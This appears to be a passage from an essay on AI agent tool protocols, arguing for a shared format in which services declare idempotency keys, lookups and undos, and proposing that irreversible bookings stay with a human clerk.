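Shared standards reduce the work. If 12 frameworks each need their own wrapper for 200 services, developers must write and maintain 2,400 wrappers. If every service describes its keys, lookups and undos in one common format, developers need only 200 descriptions and 12 programs to read them. This is the best economic argument for making that format part of the tool protocol, although providers would still have to build the features they describe.

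Harness makers face mixed demands. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed declarations than the protocol has. Both groups are more likely to accept safeguards that need no prompt, such as automatic keys and staged files.

Until providers offer more, a deployer can sort its tools by what each one supports. A travel agency can give its agent a payment tool with idempotency keys and a lookup, and an airline tool that only places holds. If another airline offers neither holds nor cancellations, the agent can find the flight and fill in the form, and a clerk can submit it.
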